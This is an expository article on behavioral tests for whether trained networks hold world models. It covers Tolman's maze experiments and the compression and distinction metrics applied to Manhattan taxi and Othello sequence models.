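# Behavioral Tests for World Models in Trained Agents and Sequence Models

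## World models and the logic of behavioral tests

A world model is a learned structure that captures the states of an environment and how actions change them. The term matters in artificial intelligence because a neural network can perform well without one. A network that gives correct driving directions may have learned how the streets connect, or it may have memorized many routes or picked up rules of thumb that work for the trips people usually take. In a behavioral test, a researcher tries to distinguish these possibilities by changing the task and observing what the network does, without examining its inner workings.

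Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can use rewards and punishments to learn which actions to take. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of decision making in animals and people, describes such problems in terms of states, actions, transitions and utilities. A state consists of the facts about the present situation that determine what can happen next. For a taxi, these might be the intersection where it stands and the passenger's destination, but not the color of the car. A transition is the change of state that an action causes. Utilities measure how good or bad each state is, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

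A reinforcement learning agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward signal. A sequence model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next item in a sequence, which could be the next turn in a taxi route, the next move in a game or the next word in a text. Both are now usually neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations. If a network tracks the taxi's position, it does so in its activations, and researchers can look for the position there with small classifiers called activation probes.

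Engineers also build world models on purpose. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, represents such a system as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state, the next observation o and the reward r, given the present state s and an action a. Start-ups now use the term for simulators of physical space for robots and video games. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who founded one of these companies, describes "world model" as one of the most overloaded terms in the field. These systems contain a world model by design, though it may be inaccurate. The tests discussed here are for networks that learned some other task and may have formed a world model implicitly.

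Researchers disagree about what it means for a network to have a world model. On a behavioral definition, a network has one if its behavior fits the true environment. On a structural definition, it has one if it contains and uses an internal structure that matches the environment. A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. For a small enough environment, a huge table of answers could produce flawless behavior without containing anything like a map. A network could also contain an accurate map that influences only some of its choices.

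### The rivals to a world model

The simplest alternative to a world model is a memorized route, a stored list of moves from a particular start to a particular goal. The list works as long as nothing along the way changes, but it contains no information about streets off the route.

An agent that uses cached values stores a number for each state, or for each action in each state, that estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. Waiting to see all of that reward would take too long, so the agent updates its estimates after each step. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, a standard learning rule shifts the stored value V(s) by a small fraction of r + V(s′) − V(s), the difference between a new estimate that includes the observed reward and the old one. Dolan and Dayan call this model-free control. It takes little computation because the agent only has to compare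 stored numbers to choose an action. But the numbers do not record which outcomes they came from, so when the environment changes, they stay out of date until the agent has experienced the consequences.

An agent with a world model can plan by predicting the states that each sequence of actions would lead to, adding up the rewards and picking the sequence with the highest total. If a reward changes or a transition is blocked, the result changes at once. Planning further ahead takes much more computation because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with each additional step.

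Local heuristics are rules of thumb that depend only on what is in front of the agent, such as "take the street that points toward the destination." They need little memory and can work well in places the agent has never visited.

Real learners may combine these mechanisms. Dolan and Dayan review a series of experiments in which people made two-step choices, and a mixture of planning and cached values fitted those choices best. A test may therefore find that an agent relies partly on a world model.

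### A street closes

Success on a test is evidence for a world model only if rival mechanisms would produce different behavior on that test. A small street grid can illustrate this requirement.

Three streets run east to west and three run north to south, which makes nine intersections. The columns are labeled A, B and C from west to east, and the rows 1, 2 and 3 from south to north. Row 1 and column C are main roads, where each block takes one minute. Every other block takes two. The trip starts at A1 in the southwest corner and ends at C3 in the northeast. The fastest route goes two blocks east and then two blocks north, and takes four minutes. The grid is a finite automaton because it has a finite set of intersections and fixed rules for moving between them, so the right answer to any question about it is easy to compute.

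Four drivers make this trip. The memorizer carries a list of the fastest route for each of the 72 pairs of start and destination. The cached-value driver has learned how many minutes remain to C3 for each direction at each intersection. The rule follower takes a main road if one leads toward the destination, and otherwise takes any open street that does. When stuck, this driver turns back and does not re-enter the street just left. The map user knows how the streets connect and works out the route. On an ordinary day all four make the same turns and arrive in four minutes, so repeating the trip under those conditions would not show which of them has the map, no matter how many times they drove it.

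Now the city closes the block between C1 and C2, and each driver discovers the barrier on reaching C1. The map user deletes that block and plans a new six-minute route: back to B1, north to B2, east to C2, and north to C3. The memorizer's stored route from C1 to C3 begins with the closed block. Backing up to B1 doesn't help, because the stored route from there leads straight back to C1. The cached-value driver also returns to the barrier from B1, because the stored estimates there are three minutes for going east and five for going north. This driver turns north only after wasted trips have raised the estimate for east.

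The rule follower, however, gets through. After coming back from C1, this driver may not go east again, so turns north and reaches C3 in six or seven minutes. The barrier therefore exposes the memorizer and the cached-value driver, but it doesn't distinguish the map user from a driver with a decent rule of thumb. An experimenter could separate those two by having a radio bulletin announce the closure before anyone sets off. The map user would turn north at B1 and never see the barrier. The other three would drive up to it, because at A1 and B1 they consult only the memorized list, the stored figures or the streets in view, and the bulletin changes none of these. Researchers use the same idea in revaluation tests, which change one fact and check whether choices elsewhere adjust.

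Even this result may not rule out memorization. A driver who had memorized a second list for days when that block is closed would pass both tests, so an experimenter has to know or control what the driver practiced on.

### Tolman's rats

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In the first half of the twentieth century, most learning theorists held that reward strengthens connections between a stimulus and a response. Edward Tolman thought that rats in a maze learn something closer to a map of it, which he called a cognitive map. Many philosophers and psychologists read this as an early theory of inner representations, but in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that this reading distorts Tolman's text by viewing it through later psychology.

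In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end every day, while others found none until day 11. According to *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure from Macmillan, the rats first fed on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those rewarded every day. If reward had to build up the right connections turn by turn, one meal should not have been enough. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward and used it once they had a reason to, an effect known as latent learning.

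The experiment is less decisive than its reputation suggests. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found persistent errors, including the claims that the experiment proved reinforcement unnecessary, that behavioral theories could not explain it, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation. The design does count against one rival explanation, a slow build-up of habits that depends entirely on food, but it does not test every account of what the unrewarded rats learned in ten days of wandering.

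Another 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, described in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006), is similar to the closed street. Rats learned three paths of different lengths to one food box. The middle path rejoined the shortest one before the food. When the experimenters blocked the shortest path before that junction, the rats took the middle path. When the block was beyond the junction, closing both paths, the rats went directly to the longest one. Rats with a fixed order of preference would have taken the middle path in both cases. However, the rats had used every path before, so the experiment did not show whether they could work out a new one.

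Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tried to show that in 1946 with what became known as the sunburst maze. They trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a runway through several right-angled turns to food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After five full runs, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the old route and attached 18 new paths that fanned out from the platform. One of them, path 6, led close to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that ran to the end of a path, 19 (36 percent) chose path 6. The chance rate was 8.3 percent, because the experimenters excluded six shorter paths on the far side and let any rat that picked one of them choose again.

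The finding entered the textbooks, but other laboratories mostly failed to reproduce it. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. The animals, or people in some studies, favored the shortcut in 17 percent of the experiments, favored a path next to the old route in 32 percent, and showed no preference in 26 percent. This classification favored the shortcut, because a tie between it and another kind of path counted as a shortcut. Two research groups closely copied the original apparatus and training schedule and still did not find the effect. Duvelle and Grieves found no single factor that explains why Tolman's rats behaved differently.

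Later rat experiments give little support to critics' long-standing suspicion that the rats simply ran toward the lamp, which would have made them look as if they were using a map. In a circular version of the maze, most rats chose paths beside the old route that led directly away from both the food and the light. They may have been repeating the movement that used to work. The psychologist David Olton suggested instead that an animal might sensibly try to rejoin the familiar route beyond the obstruction. Duvelle and Grieves checked this by working out which of the two neighboring paths was more likely to cross the old route. An animal trying to rejoin the route should prefer that path, but they found no such preference across the experiments.

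People do seem to follow the light. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality and tested 60 participants in three groups. Participants who trained and tested in diffuse light did not pick the path that led to the goal. Those who saw a light above the goal throughout were more likely to head toward it. When the light moved before the test, participants chose paths unsystematically. Participants then pointed toward the goal, and Duvelle and Grieves note that the group that most often took the shortcut pointed no better than the others. Participants also drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze, whether or not they had chosen the path to the goal. Some evidently knew more about the layout than their choice of path revealed, so failing a shortcut test is weak evidence that the subject lacks a map.

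Rats have done better in other mazes. Singer and colleagues trained rats to find food in the central box of a three-armed maze and in one of the two side boxes. They then shut the usual entrances to the side arms and opened two new alleys from the central box. With plain arms, ten rats chose the correct alley 49 percent of the time, which is chance. A later experiment lined the side arms with different materials, which the rats could not see from the point of choice, and 15 of 20 rats chose correctly on their first test. The researchers concluded that landmarks during training had let the rats form a simple map. That is plausible, but these rats were also much younger, received extra training and spent 30 seconds shut in the wrong arm after each mistake, so the landmarks may not fully explain the improvement.

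Duvelle and Grieves see good evidence for cognitive maps in other behavior and in brain recordings, but they criticize the shortcut test. A shortcut reveals a map only if it is new to the animal, yet a new environment tends to make a rat explore or become frightened. In one of the replications, 53 percent of the rats never settled on a path. Many later experimenters switched from mazes to levers, which gave them closer control over what an animal saw and did. They trained a rat to press a lever for a food, made that food unpalatable, and tested whether the rat still pressed.

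## Metrics that compare a sequence model with a finite automaton

Board games and street maps give researchers even closer control than lever experiments with rats, because a computer can work out every legal move in every position. Here the test subject is a sequence model trained only on lists of moves. In the next-move test, a researcher gives the model a history of moves and checks whether the next move it rates most probable is legal. The score is the share of predictions that are legal.

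Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this test in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 chess games, each written as a list of squares, so "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moved to b5. The model never saw a board or the rules. The researchers then gave it 51 to 100 moves of an unfamiliar game and the starting square of the next move, and had it predict where the piece would go. The prediction was legal 97.7 percent of the time. Most of the 64 squares are illegal for any given piece, so the model must have learned a good deal about which piece stood where and what blocked its way.

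A stricter count gave a lower average, 85.6 percent. If a bishop had five legal destination squares, for example, Toshniwal and colleagues counted how many of the model's five most probable squares were legal. They expected this gap because the training games came from real play and contained "meaningful" moves, not every move the rules permit, so training did little to raise the probability of legal but pointless moves.

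### What it means to recover an automaton

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, worked out what a perfect score would require. They assume that the environment is a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of moves, a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and move (this makes it deterministic), a starting state, and a set of accepting states. In their version, any illegal move leads to a reject state with no way out, and every other state is accepting. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, and each pairing of a current intersection with a destination is a separate state, so there are about 21 million states.

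Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q. Let M(h) be the set of continuations that the model allows after history h, meaning that it gives every move along the way a probability above zero. The model recovers the automaton if

M(h) = L(q) for every accepting state q and every history h that leads to q.

A sequence model has a world model in the purely behavioral sense if, in every state, it allows every legal continuation and no illegal one, whichever history led to that state.

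Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal history, the moves to which the model gives a probability above zero are exactly the legal ones. Recovery implies this directly, since a single move is a continuation of length one. The converse holds because a continuation is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal at its turn, and the model allows a continuation exactly when it allows each of those moves.

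The next-move test is weaker than the condition in the proof, so the proof does not validate the test. It checks only the model's top prediction, so a model could ignore half of the legal moves and still score 100 percent. It also averages over many histories, and a model that is nearly always right about the next move may have learned almost nothing about the state.

Vafa and colleagues use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can look almost perfect at predicting legal moves without tracking the state. Two players take turns dropping disks into a vertical grid with seven columns until the grid is full, and nobody wins. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can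 hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column, where every move is legal, is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent.

The example depends on the tall grid. With the six rows of an ordinary Connect-4 set, only 34 percent of states have no full column, so the guesser would soon choose an illegal move. The next-move test works well only when different states quickly lead to different legal moves.

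### States as sets of possible futures

The remedy is to look further ahead than one move. The mathematical basis is a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Call two histories h₁ and h₂ equivalent if no continuation can tell them apart:

for every continuation x, h₁x is legal if and only if h₂x is legal.

Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if this relation sorts all possible histories into a finite number of groups. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each group, so any two different states q₁ and q₂ have different sets of legal continuations, L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂). A researcher can check, without inspecting a model's internals, whether it groups histories in the same way.

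But the continuation that separates two states may be long. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two Connect-4 boards with the same open columns. The shortest continuation that is legal on only one board has four moves, and others have 30. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both boards and so don't distinguish them.

The interior of a pair of states, L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂), is the set of continuations that are legal from both. The boundary, B(q₁, q₂), is the set of minimal continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. A continuation is minimal if every shorter opening part of it is in the interior, so it becomes illegal from q₂ only at its last move.

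A game with two columns that hold two disks each is small enough to work through by hand. The history "1" leaves one disk in column 1, and the history "2" leaves one disk in column 2. These are different states, but they have the same legal next moves because both columns still have room. The interior consists of the continuations that are legal after both histories, which are 1, 2, 12 and 21. The minimal continuations that are legal after "1" but not after "2" are 22, 122 and 212, since the last move of each would put a third disk in column 2 after "2". The continuation 221 is also legal only after "1", but it isn't minimal because its first two moves, 22, are already illegal after "2".

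Two fractions measure how well a model reproduces such a boundary. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after h₁ and rejects after h₂:

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(h₁) \ M(h₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, and the backslash means "but not in." Boundary precision starts from the model instead. The researcher collects the minimal continuations that the model allows after h₁ but not after h₂, which form the model's own boundary B_M(h₁, h₂), and computes the share of them that really are legal from q₁ but not from q₂:

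precision = |B_M(h₁, h₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_M(h₁, h₂)|

The distinction metric samples pairs of different states, picks a history leading to each, and averages precision and recall over the pairs. In the two-column game, a uniform guesser passes the next-move test after "1" and after "2". But it allows all three sequences that distinguish the two states (22, 122 and 212) after both histories, so its distinction recall is 0/3. Its precision is undefined because its own boundary is empty.

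To compute the compression metric, Vafa and colleagues sample two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty and recall is undefined, so they use only precision. They count precision as 1 if the model's boundary is also empty. Otherwise it is 0, because no continuation can be both legal and illegal from the same state. For example, the histories "12" and "21" both put one disk in each column, so a model that allows move 2 after "12" but not after "21" fails.

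The uniform guesser passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, including "12" and "21". Compression measures only whether a model is consistent, so a high score is little evidence that the model is right unless distinction is also high.

The pattern is different for a model that follows a rule of thumb, such as forbidding only a third consecutive disk in the same column. This model correctly allows 22 after "1" and rejects it after "2", where the third 2 in a row would break the rule. But it allows 122 and 212 after both histories, so its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1 because the one difference it detects is real. It fails on compression because it allows 22 after "21" but not after "12", although the two boards are identical.

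| Model of the two-column game | Next move after "1" or "2" | Distinction recall | Distinction precision | Compression of "12" and "21" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guesser | always legal | 0/3 | undefined | pass |
| "No three in a row" | always legal | 1/3 | 1/1 | fail |
| True rules | always legal | 3/3 | 3/3 | pass |

### Estimating the scores

The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so Vafa and colleagues sample them instead of listing them all. To measure compression on the street map, they pick a random state (an intersection) and a random history length, then walk backwards from the intersection twice to get two different histories of that length. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history, using only moves with a probability above 0.01. The pair passes only if every move in those continuations also has a probability above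 0.01 after the other history.

A threshold of 0.01 replaces the zero in the definition of recovery because a trained network gives every move a nonzero probability. With a threshold of zero, the network would count as allowing every move, and no metric could distinguish it from the uniform guesser.

Sampling makes the compression score an upper bound. One bad continuation proves that the model treats the two histories differently, but the test can miss a difference even when all 30 sampled continuations are good. If one continuation in 50 would reveal a difference, a sample of 30 would miss it 55 percent of the time. In a check on one of the taxi models, the score was 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.10 with 30, a drop that is in the expected direction but within the margin of error. The test also samples continuations only after the first history, so it may miss extra moves that the model allows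 only after the second.

To measure distinction, Vafa and colleagues approximate the true boundary by listing the possible continuations of up to five moves, and approximate the model's boundary by sampling 30 continuations. They average the results over 1,000 pairs of states. Raising the five-move limit made little difference on the street map, but it would matter more for the pair of Connect-4 boards, where the boundary extends to 30 moves.

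Other researchers have adopted the method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes a new way to train sequence models. It calls next-move accuracy a limited diagnostic and reports compression on the same taxi data.

### The need for a known automaton

Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation. Researchers need to know the automaton to find two histories that end in the same state and to decide which continuations are legal. Nobody has such an automaton for ordinary conversation or for most of what happens in the physical world. No finite automaton can represent some rules, such as matching brackets nested to any depth, because they require counting without limit.

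Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the restriction to finite automata by testing only for soundness, meaning that the model never picks an illegal move after a legal history. The test still requires knowing the rules. Soundness is also weaker than recovery, since a model could be sound while ignoring most legal moves.

### The choice of threshold

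Balogh and Jelasity also object that the probability threshold is "ad hoc." The concern is reasonable, because nothing in the theory favors 0.01 over 0.001. Vafa and colleagues had repeated their tests with other values. These are the results for their best taxi model, which they trained on random routes through Manhattan:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
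| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold falls, the model counts as allowing more moves, until it begins to resemble the uniform guesser, with near-perfect compression and very poor recall. No threshold gives a perfect result on all three measures, so changing the threshold does not overturn the finding that the model did not recover the map. How far the model fell short is much less certain, because at 0.0001 it passes 79 percent of compression pairs and makes almost no distinction errors, a much better result than at 0.01.

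They also tried rules without a fixed threshold. One accepts the k most probable moves, and another accepts the smallest group of most probable moves whose combined probability exceeds some level, such as 99 percent. None of the models recovered the map under these rules either, and the one trained on random routes still did best overall. The first rule is a poor fit for streets because intersections differ in their number of exits. Accepting the top four moves everywhere would produce errors even in a model with a perfect map.

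### Legal moves that nobody makes

A model may give a legal move a very low probability because the move is unwise. Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on good chess games does not teach a model to separate illegal moves from strategically bad ones, since both are missing from the data. The same problem arises with a taxi model trained only on shortest routes. It has seen hardly any examples of a driver turning away from the destination, so it may give such a turn a probability below 0.01 even where a street exists. The definition of recovery counts this as an error, even though the model may have an accurate map of the streets.

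The robustness checks answer part of this objection. If a model gave unwise moves a low probability and illegal moves a much lower one, some smaller threshold should accept the unwise moves and still reject the illegal ones. For the model trained on shortest routes, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised distinction recall only from 0.18 to 0.29. This result is inconclusive, because a model that has seen only efficient routes could assign similarly tiny probabilities to both kinds of move. The model trained on random routes provides better evidence. Its training data contained all kinds of legal turns, including many that led away from the destination, but the model still failed about half of the compression pairs at the standard threshold.

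### One bad continuation

The compression metric is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves. If a model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each move, it would pass only 8 percent of pairs. The cutoff makes the metric stricter still, because a pair fails if a move has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other, even though the two probabilities are almost the same.

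Vafa and colleagues found that their model trained on random routes scored 100 percent on compression when they looked only one move ahead, but 50 percent with full continuations. They take this as evidence that short tests miss real faults, which is a good reason to use long continuations.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) interpret the effect of long continuations differently. They took pairs of 12-move histories that met at the same intersection and moved the destination further away without changing the turns. Compression fell from 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away to 0.167 for those 61 to 99 moves away. They conclude that the score largely reflects mistakes later in the trip rather than confusion about where the two histories met.

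Continuation length alone can't explain the drop. As the distance to the destination rose from 31 to 45 moves to 61 to 99 moves, the median continuation grew only from 83 moves to 85, while compression fell from 0.700 to 0.167. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to situations that were rare in training, such as being deep into a trip and still far from the destination. A low score still shows that the model has not recovered the automaton, since recovery covers rare situations too, but it does not show where in the trip the model went wrong.

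### Measuring the degree of failure

One response is to replace pass or fail with a matter of degree. Laufer and Kleinberg do this in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* with two numbers, ε and δ. Kleinberg also worked on the original metrics. Histories that lead to the same state should produce behavior that differs by at most ε. When histories lead to different states, the model's probabilities for the continuations that distinguish those states should differ by at least δ. (Here ε is a limit on disagreement, not the probability threshold for a single move.) Under the graded version, a small shift in the probability of one unlikely move would no longer count as much as losing track of the position entirely.

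Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to chess in *Tracking World States with Language Models*. They gave the language model GPT-4o a list of moves and had it write out the resulting board. They then played random legal continuations from that board and counted how many were also legal on the true board, which gives a kind of precision. Playing continuations from the true board and checking them on the model's board gives recall. A board missing one king matches the true board on almost every square but permits very different play, and these scores reflect that difference.

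Long continuations are a problem here too. If a share p of moves is legal at each step, only pᵐ of the continuations are still legal after m steps. With p = 0.9, that is 66 percent after four moves and 12 percent after 20. The number of samples needed to measure this share grows exponentially with m. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the share that stays legal at each step and multiply the results, so the number of samples grows only with about the square of m. In their test of GPT-4o, they looked four moves ahead.

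## Taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles under coherence and detour tests

Vafa and colleagues applied their metrics to three navigation models they trained on taxi routes, two existing models of the board game Othello, and eight language models solving seating puzzles. Most of these models did their ordinary task well, but only one of the Othello models scored close to perfect on compression and distinction.

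### Three ways to learn Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built their taxi routes from public records of Manhattan rides in early 2014. They matched the real pickup and dropoff points to the nearest intersections and used a computer to generate the moves between them. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a one-way link between neighboring intersections, so a two-way block counts as two. A typical intersection has only two exits. Each street has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SW, and no intersection has two exits with the same label, so a starting point and a list of labels determine exactly one route.

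Each training sequence consists of a start, a destination, the compass label of every move, and an end marker. It contains no coordinates, so a model can learn the layout only from the moves. The researchers built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths.** They computed the shortest route for each real ride, which gave 2.9 million sequences.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** They added a random delay to every street, as traffic would, and did this 50 times. The same trip could then produce several routes, and the total rose to 31 million sequences.
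- **Random walks.** They ignored the real rides. Each walk began at a random intersection and took a random exit at every step, and the place where it happened to stop became its destination. This set has 91 million sequences.

The researchers trained transformers with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each set and kept whichever size predicted unseen routes better. They kept the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets. No start-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

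All three models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of origin and destination, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The table gives their scores on the other tests, with an untrained network for comparison. The activation probe is linear and predicts the taxi's current intersection from the model's last layer.

| Training data | Next-move test | Activation probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
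|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models do well enough on the next-move test and the probe to seem to have learned the city, although the next-move scores are rounded and no model was quite perfect. However, the two models trained on efficient routes do badly on both new metrics. The random-walk model almost never confuses two different states, but it fails half of the compression pairs.

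Beckmann and colleagues reproduced these scores by running the original code on the released models. They got compression scores of 0.101, 0.054 and 0.524.

The comparison between training sets is not entirely even, though, because the test histories are random walks. They resemble the random-walk training data and look nothing like efficient taxi rides. The other two models' low scores still count against them, since a driver with a good map could follow a wandering route. But those scores reflect both a poor grasp of the streets and unfamiliar input.

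### Drawing the map that the routes imply

A compression score of 0.50 is hard to picture, so Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes would require. They sampled 6,400 random start and destination pairs and had the model generate a route for each. They started the drawing with a map of the real intersections but no streets.

An algorithm then follows each route and draws streets as it goes. If a move is legal in the real Manhattan, the algorithm draws the real street. Otherwise, it adds a street that doesn't exist. Suppose a route goes north from an intersection that has no street to the north. The algorithm checks how far the rest of the route could continue from each intersection within half a mile, then draws a street labeled "north" to the one from which the route gets furthest, even if that intersection lies to the east.

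This procedure favors the model. It draws a false street only when a route cannot be completed without one, and then picks the endpoint that best fits the remaining moves. If every route were valid, the map would contain no false streets. The algorithm has limits because it could otherwise fit almost anything. In the strictest version, no intersection may have more than four exits, the maximum in the real map, and no false street may be longer than half a mile. Under those limits, the algorithm could not complete 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes. With up to eight exits and false streets of up to a mile, it still could not complete 1,323.

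The resulting map of the random-walk model, the best of the three, has some streets that are labeled northwest but run east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

A model with a perfect map would still produce some false streets if it occasionally wrote down the wrong move. To test this explanation, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and mislabeled one move in 20 percent of them, matching the share of invalid routes from the random-walk model. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was, so random errors at that rate do not explain how inaccurate the model's map was.

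The control does not rule out that a model has an accurate map but loses its place on it. After a single wrong label, a corrupted route still continues from the next intersection along the real street, so the algorithm can repair the damage with one short link. If a model lost its place, its later moves might fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add longer and stranger streets. Beckmann and colleagues argue from the activations of the random-walk model that this happens.

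The random pairs were also harder than the trips in the training data, and the share of valid routes fell from above 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew more maps from 50,000 routes whose starts and destinations followed the training distribution. These maps also contained false streets, so unfamiliar trips do not fully explain the false streets.

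### Detours

The detour test shows whether such faults matter to someone who wants directions. The model picks its most probable move at each step, but with a fixed probability the researchers replace that move with either a random legal move (a random detour) or the legal move the model ranks lowest (an adversarial detour). They always leave a valid way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. The table shows the share of trips that the models completed validly.

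| Training data | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
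| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

With random detours at 10 percent of moves, the shortest-path model completed 8 percent of its trips and the random-walk model completed all of them. With detours at 75 percent of moves, the random-walk model still completed 74 percent of trips when the detours were random and 51 percent when they were adversarial.

Even a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move cut the shortest-path model's share of valid trips by 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 5 points. Routes in its training set average about 38 moves, and a trip of that length has roughly a 32 percent chance of including at least one detour. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a single unplanned turn was usually enough to ruin the trip, whereas the map user in the closed-street example would have planned again from the new position.

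The random-walk model had an advantage here too, since its training data contained only random turns. A shortest-path model's training data contains no examples of a taxi going the wrong way and recovering. The model's collapse shows that, after a wrong turn, it cannot use whatever it learned about the streets, but it does not show how much the model learned.

The test also mixes knowledge of the streets with skill at planning. A trip is valid only if it ends at the destination, and a model trained on aimless walks has had little practice reaching a distant place with few moves to spare. Beckmann and colleagues reran the hardest condition, adversarial detours at 75 percent, on 10,000 trips. The random-walk model completed 64 percent of them, somewhat better than in the original test. It made an illegal move, one for which no street exists, on 26 percent and stopped in the wrong place on 11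 percent. Poor planning alone would not explain the illegal moves, which account for most of the failures.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing disks on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's disks between the new disk and another of the player's own. The trapped disks then change color. One move can alter much of the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

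Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained for an earlier study, one on games from championship tournaments and one on synthetic games. The two had looked about equally good on the next-move test and on activation probes. The new metrics separated them completely:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% random detours | Valid games, 10% random detours | Valid games, 50% adversarial detours |
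|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The synthetic model's scores are evidence against the complaint that the compression metric is too strict for any real network. The model, a trained transformer, passed on 98 percent of the pairs with the same threshold (0.01) and number of sampled continuations (30) as in the taxi test.

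The championship model's score of zero is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of them had reached, so that each board had two histories to compare. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards probably come from the opening, and the moves leading to them are unlike those of tournament players. The championship model was therefore tested on unfamiliar histories, just as the shortest-path taxi model was. It may also have given legal but bad moves a probability below the threshold. Its failure under detours is similarly ambiguous, since a detour in the middle of a tournament game is usually a bad move. The results do show that what the model learned about the rules does not extend far beyond the games that good players play.

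### Why varied data may help

In both settings, models trained on random sequences recovered more structure than models trained on goal-directed ones. Coverage is probably part of the reason, since shortest paths leave out legal but inefficient turns as well as illegal ones. In the random walks, each exit of a two-exit intersection has a probability of one half and every illegal move has a probability of zero, so training teaches the model to give legal moves much higher probability than illegal ones.

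A model trained on purposeful routes can also use shortcuts. When every taxi heads for its destination, the model can predict many moves from the general direction of travel, as the rule follower did in the small street grid. Direction helps little with a random walk, where the best predictor of the next move is the set of exits at the current intersection, so the model has to track its location.

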